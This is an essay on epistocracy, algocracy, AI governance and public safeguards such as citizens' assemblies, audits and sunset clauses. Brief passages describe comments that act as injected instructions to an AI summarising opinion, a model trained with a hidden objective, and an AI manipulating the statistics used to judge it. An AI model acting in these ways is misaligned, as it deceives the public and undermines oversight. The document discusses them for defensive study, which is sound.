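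Brennan's case for epistocracy depends on an "anti-authority tenet": if some citizens are ignorant, unreasonable or incompetent about politics, this justifies denying them power over others. He doesn't claim that knowledge gives anyone the right to rule. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that a nutritionist may not force a healthy diet on people.

One of Brennan's proposals is more subtle than an exam for voters. Everyone states their preferences, gives details such as income and race, and takes a quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if everyone had got full marks. This deals with much of the worry about graduates, since the public's mix of classes and races stays the same in the estimate. Brennan wants to test such ideas on a small scale first, and supports them only if they work better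 than democracy. But someone would have to write the quiz, and a party that controlled it could do a lot of damage.

In *Rights Theory, Democracy* (2016), Brennan accepts that restricting the vote implies that some citizens have worse political judgement than others. He doesn't think this objection is decisive, and it would be odd to keep much worse laws only to avoid an insult. A more serious problem is that the citizens who keep their votes would rule over those who lose them. Even if those who lose their votes are too ignorant to rule, that doesn't explain why they should obey the others.

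Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already tends to put more knowledgeable people in charge, so countries don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy. They also argue that it does this in ways that avoid Estlund's objections. Voters can pick a capable candidate without anyone officially declaring some citizens wiser than others.

### Landemore's case for diverse groups

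Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, questions whether the few would govern better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group can outperform a small group of experts, even if each expert is better than each member of the larger group. Very able people often have similar training, so they get stuck on a problem at the same point, while somebody who thinks differently may see a way past it.

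Her argument draws on work by the social scientist Scott Page, including a formula for what happens when a group averages its guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their guesses

The spread is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose a new tax will raise £20 billion, and three experts and three citizens try to predict the amount.

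| | Guesses (£ billion) | Average guess | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23, 24, 25 | 24 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |
| Citizens | 11, 14, 38 | 21 | 147 | 146 | 1 |

Every citizen's estimate is further from the truth than every expert's, but the citizens' average is much closer than the experts' average. Some citizens overestimate and others underestimate, so their errors mostly cancel out. The experts all overestimate by similar amounts, so averaging their estimates doesn't remove the error.

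The formula doesn't guarantee that citizens will do better. If they shared a prejudice about taxes, their errors would add up too. The same problem limits Condorcet's theorem about yes-or-no questions. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,000 voters is right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98 per cent. Estlund therefore overstates the result when he calls a group of 1,000 almost certain to be right. But if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance, a majority of 10,000 is almost always wrong. Estlund points out that people in a racist society could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions about race. The theorem also assumes that voters don't copy one another.

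Experts could get any benefit of varied opinions by listening to everybody and then voting among themselves. Landemore replies that nobody knows in advance whose experience the next problem will need. For example, a government that leaves out bus drivers may not realize it needs their experience until it redesigns the buses.

AI challenges her argument more than human experts do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that the argument assumes people think in broadly similar ways, and that it may not extend to a system whose abilities are unlike those of any human group. A model trained on the writing of millions of people might also combine more perspectives than any parliament. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, so consulting a thousand of them adds little diversity.

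If AI governed better than any human group, Landemore's argument would no longer favour democracy. *The Perfect Politician* (2024) goes further and concludes that leading theories in political philosophy suggest democracy may then become obsolete. According to *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, one reason to keep democracy anyway is that a people needs the chance to achieve something morally worthwhile together. For example, citizens who abolish child labour because they have come to see that it is wrong achieve something they would not have achieved if an AI had abolished it for them.

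### Danaher's threat of algocracy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) applies the word "algocracy" to ordinary government in which algorithms structure how people take part. Machines don't have to seize power for this to happen. A tax office might use software that chooses whom to audit only when an official asks, software that searches all the time and sends recommendations to officials, or software that issues court summonses without anybody checking them.

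People often complain that such systems are hidden, in that they collect and use personal data without consent. Danaher thinks it is equally serious, and perhaps worse, when humans can't understand how a system reaches its decisions. Courts can deal with secret data collection as a violation of privacy. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data for up to two years. But if a system's reasoning is beyond human understanding, even full disclosure would not let citizens take a meaningful part in decisions that the state forces them to obey.

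He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. Results matter to him too, but he doesn't think they are enough, however good they are. For example, a court that reached more accurate verdicts by treating witnesses cruelly would not be legitimate.

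Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. Workers could once find a book because the books were kept together. Under "chaotic storage", software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan, and workers can't find anything without the software. They know why the system exists, and it works very well. Danaher fears that governments will adopt systems one at a time for equally good reasons, until nobody can follow how they work together.

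Danaher thinks that respecting people as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that an algorithmic system uses, though not every line of code. Taxpayers, for example, would need to know something about how an auditing system works, not only its purpose. Such scrutiny is difficult because companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to explain, and each algorithm depends on many others.

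He still doubts that people should resist by blocking or dismantling these systems. The technology is everywhere and easy to overlook, so resistance might fail. It might also do harm, because a short-staffed tax office that can't find evaders without software collects less money for schools and hospitals. Software could even be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, although programmers can build the same prejudices into it.

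Accommodating the systems is hardly easier. Danaher considers four ways of keeping people involved, including human review, cognitive enhancement and letting citizens record officials as officials record them. Human review fails if the reviewers can't follow the systems' reasoning, and if only specialists can follow it, they become a new elite. Drugs or implants that improve thinking might make people more equal to one another, but would leave them far behind the algorithms. Recording officials would provide more data without improving citizens' understanding.

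The remaining idea is to give everyone an AI assistant, which Danaher thought would soon be possible, or to merge people with machines, which he considered much more speculative. He worried that other people would have to build the assistants and that large organisations would have much better data. He also noted that top players could be a disadvantage in chess teams of humans and computers because they second-guessed the computer too often. Assistants might therefore teach people to defer more. His best hope was to combine legal review with better human understanding, but he was not confident that this would happen in time.

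*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that he may overestimate the problem. Many public systems use fairly simple models, and researchers are developing ways to explain the complicated ones. But Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations can create a new dependence, whether they involve publishing how a system works or telling people what would have changed its decision. A woman who learns that she would have received a benefit if she had earned £500 less still has to rely on somebody else to tell her whether the rule makes sense.

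Rost separates reasoning that people can't yet inspect from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access to it. Better tools can solve only the first problem. COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal sentencing, was a simple statistical model, but outsiders couldn't examine it because its developer claimed a trade secret. A government that buys such a system could insist on seeing how it works, but no contract can make a superhuman forecast simple enough for a voter to check.

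### Whose rights does incomprehensible rule violate?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks Danaher's argument is too simple, because being hard to understand makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties the government owes the public. For example, if nobody can tell a family why they lost a benefit, they may be unable to appeal. On this view, the wrong is the lost appeal rather than the complexity of the software.

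This is an improvement because it explains why people don't object to some things they can't understand. Hardly any passengers understand an aircraft's control software, but they accept it if it is safe and somebody is accountable for crashes.

Volkov then argues that algorithms don't seem to have the duties that human rulers have, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks that rule by algorithm is illegitimate will need new arguments. But the people who install an algorithm still have duties. Albania's Constitutional Court said the same about Diella, holding that officials remain responsible for how they use AI. A minister who has a duty to give taxpayers reasons still has that duty after buying a system that can't give any. Volkov's argument therefore applies better to an imagined AI with no humans behind it than to the systems that governments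 use now.

### A vote to let AI set taxes

Suppose a country votes, by 55 per cent to 45, to let an AI set its taxes for ten years. Nobody bribes or misleads the voters, and they know the AI's instructions, who runs it, and its record, including how often it has been wrong. One version of the law lets voters cancel the arrangement in any year, while the other lets nobody cancel it until the ten years are over.

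None of these philosophers discusses this vote, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for it.

| View | Voters can cancel in any year | Nobody can cancel for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Estlund | Probably permitted, because the authority comes from the vote and not from the AI's skill | Hard to justify to people who later have good reason to doubt the AI |
| Brennan | Permitted if the AI is competent, though ignorant voters might cancel it | Permitted only as long as the AI remains competent |
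| Landemore | Defensible as a trial that the public can correct | Hard to defend, because the public can't act on what it learns |
| Danaher | Illegitimate, or at least less legitimate, if taxpayers can't follow the decisions | The same objection, with no way out |
| Volkov | Permitted unless it violates a particular right or duty | Depends on whether later voters have a right to a say |

Danaher's argument is the most restrictive. A free vote makes the decision to use the AI legitimate, but it doesn't help anyone understand the tax rates that result. Giving people full information before the vote wouldn't solve this, because they can know a system's record without understanding its reasoning. But Danaher weighs such losses against benefits, so a very large improvement in public services might change his conclusion.

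Rost discusses a more permissive test from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's record without understanding its methods. The test works less well the longer the AI is in charge. After living under its tax policy for eight years, nobody would know how the economy would have done without that policy, and a very capable AI could influence the statistics that people use to judge it.

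The vote also differs from a patient's consent to surgery, because 45 per cent of voters voted no. Estlund would probably say that the result binds them anyway, as a fair trial binds a defendant who disagrees with the verdict. That argument is much less convincing for people who had no vote. If people vote from 18 until about 80 and every age group is the same size, about one voter in six at the end of the ten years was too young to vote at the start. If voters can cancel the arrangement, these people get a say as soon as they turn 18.

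There is a reasonable case for letting an AI set taxes for ten years under a mandate that nobody can cancel. Politicians are tempted to cut taxes before elections, and the AI couldn't plan for the long term if any unpopular decision might end its mandate. Democracies already bind their future citizens through constitutions, treaties and 30-year debts. But people can read a constitution before they adopt it, as they could a fixed ten-year table of tax rates, whereas they would be agreeing to the AI's decisions before it had made them.

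A vote that nobody can reverse also creates what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. In his view, people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never misused, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, whether an AI dominates people depends almost entirely on whether they can cancel the arrangement, however good the AI's intentions.

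Ancient Rome let a dictator take over in an emergency, but for six months at most. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. His society expected him to give up power and could make him regret keeping it. The AI's term would be twenty times the Roman limit, and the AI has no reputation to lose among its neighbours.

Voters must be able to cancel the arrangement in practice as well as in law. If the finance ministry dismisses its tax economists in the third year, voters may find in the eighth year that nobody else can set the rates, and keep the AI because they are afraid to stop using it. They would then be in much the same position as voters who had given up the right to cancel.

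## Ways to use expertise and AI while keeping public control

A country that is afraid to switch off its AI tax system could have avoided the problem by keeping some of its tax economists. Like this one, many safeguards are fairly ordinary, but they cost money while nothing is going wrong and are hard to add later. The three tests applied earlier to central banks also apply to these safeguards: whether the public sets the goal, can see what is done and can withdraw the authority. Researchers have studied in some detail how to set goals, but there is much less evidence about how to take power back from an AI system.

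### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies are a smaller version of the panel Dahl proposed. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), they usually have about 30 to 200 members, who make recommendations to policymakers. People whose names are drawn can decline. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that if everyone who accepted had an equal chance of selection, the panel would probably be older and better educated than the public, so organisers adjust the odds.

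The Swiss university EPFL held an assembly on AI in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up two weekends, and the organisers chose the final 40 participants by weighted draw.

| Group | Has a university-level education | Places themselves on the right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) |
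|---|---|---|
| 734 respondents | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| 177 volunteers | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| 40 members | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The draw corrected some of the differences between volunteers and respondents, but only in traits the organisers had measured. It also gave no information about the views of the 6,266 people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off.

Members heard from experts and two national politicians, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and drafted their proposals without AI. The organisers edited the text on a large screen while everyone watched. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Members summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

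Critics of assemblies object that the organisers choose the experts, and this assembly shows why that matters. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, helped to organise it, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day. Members left with a more favourable view of AI, and one of their proposals was for lasting research funding, with EPFL among the suggested recipients.

This doesn't prove that anyone steered them. In the questionnaire before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies, so members might have wanted to fund universities anyway. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a lecture has left out. Organisers could let their critics choose some of the speakers, or let members invite their own.

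Assemblies also often lack power. The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a "working basis" for further debate. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly chosen EU citizens made 23 recommendations in November 2026 after three months' work on democracy and technology. The European Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. In Ireland, by contrast, voters repealed the constitutional ban on abortion in a 2018 referendum after an assembly recommended repeal. If there is no public vote and officials don't have to respond, an assembly may mainly let officials say they have consulted people.

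Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving such a body control over the AI that governments buy. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies would have to train their models on one of the three to win certain federal contracts, and councils would reconsider the choice every two years.

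The council would set goals for AI much as the British Treasury sets the Bank of England's inflation target, but these goals would be an incomplete contract too, because a constitution can require a model to be fair without specifying how much a village's bus service is worth compared with a city's. The council would also choose among texts that other people wrote, after three months of briefings compiled by experts from government and industry.

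### AI tools that gather public views

An assembly hears from few people, so some organisers combine it with a wider consultation. In the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care, and 41 of them then discussed it in depth, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. The organisers afterwards asked the wider public about the smaller group's ideas.

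Polis is an online tool for consulting large numbers of people. Participants see short statements one at a time, click "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own. The software then groups people who answered similarly. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the designers and organisers had a lot of influence over the results.

Organisers of Polis conversations had typically written 23 statements before anyone voted. In about half of the conversations, participants' statements appeared only if a moderator approved them, and Polis doesn't notify people whether their statements were accepted. The software sorts participants into between two and five groups, so it may divide people who mostly agree. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

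Polis also affects which statements people see. It draws them at random, but gives each a weight that includes the square of

a = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected when Polis chooses which to show, so an unpopular view may reach few people. A software error switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff could discover this because Polis's code is public and many organisers publish the votes. A consultation run on secret software could have the same biases without anyone finding out.

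Newer tools also write text. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", for example, drafts a statement that a divided group might accept, then revises it in response to criticism. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that in a study of 5,734 UK residents, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was fairly modest, at just over 56 per cent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to argue things out for themselves. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests having a human facilitator edit the AI's drafts before the group sees them, which could reduce this danger.

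Experiments with AI facilitators have produced both encouraging and worrying results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5 per cent of groups with an AI facilitator identified the correct candidate from a list, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups on their own.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide real donations among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed how they divided the money. One version lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points. In the transcripts, the AI's summaries appeared to make unusual suggestions more prominent. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, often because these felt more inclusive, although people did not take turns any more equally.

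Unlike the charity task, the candidate task had a right answer. Most political decisions involve both facts and values, so an AI facilitator could help citizens get the facts right while influencing their values, and citizens might be grateful for the influence as well as the help.

An AI that interviews citizens may have even more influence. At a workshop described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), participants from one project reported using an AI moderator to interview 81,000 people. Others warned that the AI decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers.

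Team Mirai, a Japanese party with eleven seats in the lower house, has a partial solution. Its chatbot turns a citizen's problem into a draft policy, but the party receives the summary only after the citizen confirms that it is accurate. This check can catch a distorted answer, but not a question the chatbot failed to ask. In a poll of the workshop's participants, the statement with the widest agreement was that most such tools will fail under real political incentives.

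### Whether losers accept the decision

No matter how people set a goal, some will lose, and democracy depends on their accepting the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people do so. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. About half had previously talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, including some who had been interviewed and some who had not, saw a chart of AI estimates of other people's views and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

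Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had staged this result and chosen the people on the chart so that most seemed to disagree with the participant.

Among people who had not done the interview, seeing the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, and that estimate is less certain. Opinions about the policies barely changed, so participants seem to have accepted the decision more without agreeing with it more.

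The chart did much less for people who had done the interview. Their gain in trust was only

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

The interview did make people feel more heard. Fulay and colleagues suggest that it may also have made them feel more invested, and so they reacted worse to losing. If so, interviewing people at length about their views could make defeat harder to accept.

The experiment was small and no real policy was at stake. People who didn't see the chart also got very little explanation of the result, which makes the chart look better by comparison. More worryingly, trust rose even though the majority was staged, so a government could use a similar chart to win acceptance for a false result. Some participants suspected the percentages were invented. Others wanted reasons for the decision and a chance to revise the proposal or vote again, which a chart can't replace.

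### When the public support is fake

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026, Journal of Democracy) describes an imagined European country in 2029 where hidden funders use AI to exploit worries about immigration. The AI drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportation and sends volunteers to the people most likely to sign it. It also fills online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who support the plan. The measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote.

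The people who vote for it are real, so checking their identity would not help, but they have been misled about how many of their neighbours already agree. The scenario may exaggerate how easily AI can change minds, since a chatbot's hidden arguments barely did so in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But that experiment did not test what happens when thousands of apparent neighbours say the same thing.

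Altman, a political scientist, recommends penalties for such campaigns, labels for AI-generated political content and a compulsory delay before the vote to allow moderated debate. He accepts that some AI models can already remove the hidden marks that labels would rely on. He cites Qatar as a warning against hasty votes. In November 2024, 90.6 per cent voted there to abolish legislative elections, a few weeks after the emir announced the referendum. But Qatar was not a democracy, so a longer debate might have changed little.

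Choosing people by lot offers better protection, because nobody can fill an assembly with invented people if the organisers send invitations to addresses from an official register. An open online consultation that feeds into the assembly is still vulnerable. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied how people can write comments that act as instructions to the AI summarising public opinion, making it exaggerate some views and suppress others.

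### Seeing what a system does

To judge a ranking, members of the imaginary legislature would need to know which model produced it, what instructions and data the model had, and who chose the options. A public register could provide this information for every system that affects government decisions. According to Altman, a university project has found at least 117 algorithmic systems in Chile's public agencies, including some that determine who gets priority health care or the last place in a state school.

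A list of names would not be enough, since the Veterans Affairs contractors needed the tool's instructions. But full disclosure can help people cheat. If a tax office publishes exactly what triggers an audit, evaders will know what to avoid. It could instead publish its general criteria and error rates, and show the full rules to a court or parliamentary committee.

A loyalty that someone trained into the model won't appear in its instructions. Auditors can look for one by, for example, giving the model the same bid under different company names, or by examining its training data and internal workings. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Governments should therefore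 insist that auditors get access to internals and training data. They should also have each new version checked, because an update could introduce a loyalty.

The auditors need to be independent too. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, point out that evaluators who are hired by AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company or government. They can't do much to reassure the public either. Companies could pay into a common fund and let a public agency choose the auditors, although the agency might become too close to the industry.

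Somebody in the legislature or the courts must also be able to understand the audit. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. With expert staff, members don't have to rely on what agencies and companies tell them. Members might defer to their staff instead, but they can at least question and dismiss them.

### Taking the authority back

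A sunset clause shifts the burden of winning a majority from those who want to stop an AI system to those who want to keep it. But renewal can become routine. Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the September 2001 attacks, and repeatedly extended some of them until they lapsed in 2020.

To keep renewal a real choice, a government can keep people doing some of the work. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year and each official can decide 500, so deciding them all would take 200 officials. If officials decide only a random 5 per cent of claims, without seeing the software's answer, the office needs 10. These officials keep their skills, and the office can compare their decisions with the software's. If the software failed, they could handle only a twentieth of the claims, but they could take the most urgent ones and train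 new colleagues. The main difficulty is paying for them in years when the software works well.

A second supplier also makes it easier to leave the first. The office must own its data and instructions and should practise moving them, or it may be unable to switch when it needs to. The two suppliers' models may still make the same mistakes, so having both protects the office less from bad advice than from a bad contract.

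Every decision should also have a named official who answers for it and has enough time to review and reject it. Someone who signs 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has only 2.4 minutes for each, so they mostly take the blame for decisions they can't properly check. Agencies could publish how often officials overrule the system. If officials almost never do, either the system is excellent or nobody is checking it. The agency could find out which by planting a few errors and seeing whether officials catch them.

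A right of appeal lets people affected by a decision challenge it themselves, which mattered to participants in the British experiment on perceived control. For an appeal to be meaningful, the person hearing it should look at the case before seeing the software's answer and have the power to overturn that answer. Many people won't appeal because they lack the time or don't know they can, so an agency that discovers a faulty rule should reopen every case it affected. Appeals do little about an AI that ranks bills, because no single citizen has a case to reopen, so the remedy has to come from legislators and voters.

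### Emergencies

Many of these safeguards take time. The European Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026) reports that an EU citizens' panel on emergencies needed almost three months to agree on 20 recommendations. An assembly can decide in advance what officials may do in a flood or a cyberattack, though it can't manage the emergency itself. A permanent assembly would save the time it takes to recruit members. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for one in the UK. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI.

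If malicious software is spreading through a hospital's computers, patients could die while staff wait for an official's signature. The law could let an AI system disconnect the infected machines immediately and require an official to confirm this within the hour. Staff can reconnect a computer if the system was wrong, but a counter-attack on another country can't be undone, so a person should make that decision. The distinction is rough, since even a brief disconnection could harm a patient, but it reduces the harm from delay without letting AI decide everything in a crisis. Emergency powers should also expire automatically, because officials who find them convenient have a reason to say the emergency isn't over.

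### The dangers of spreading AI widely

Giving powerful AI to everyone would make it harder for one company or government to control it, but easier for many others to misuse it. In Altman's scenario, one person with a subscription can draft a legally sound initiative that once required a team of lawyers. The same access could help people attack computer networks. If a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies, so a country that regrets the release can't reverse it.

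Restricting the most powerful models leaves them with the few organisations that already have them, which is the concentration of power that wide access was meant to prevent. Governments could leave the models with those organisations but spread control over them by letting independent auditors, courts and opposition legislators inspect them and use them under supervision. Less dangerous models could remain freely available to citizens who want to check budgets or contracts. The inspectors might still collude with the companies or miss something important, and a government that wanted to escape scrutiny would probably start by restricting the inspectors' access.
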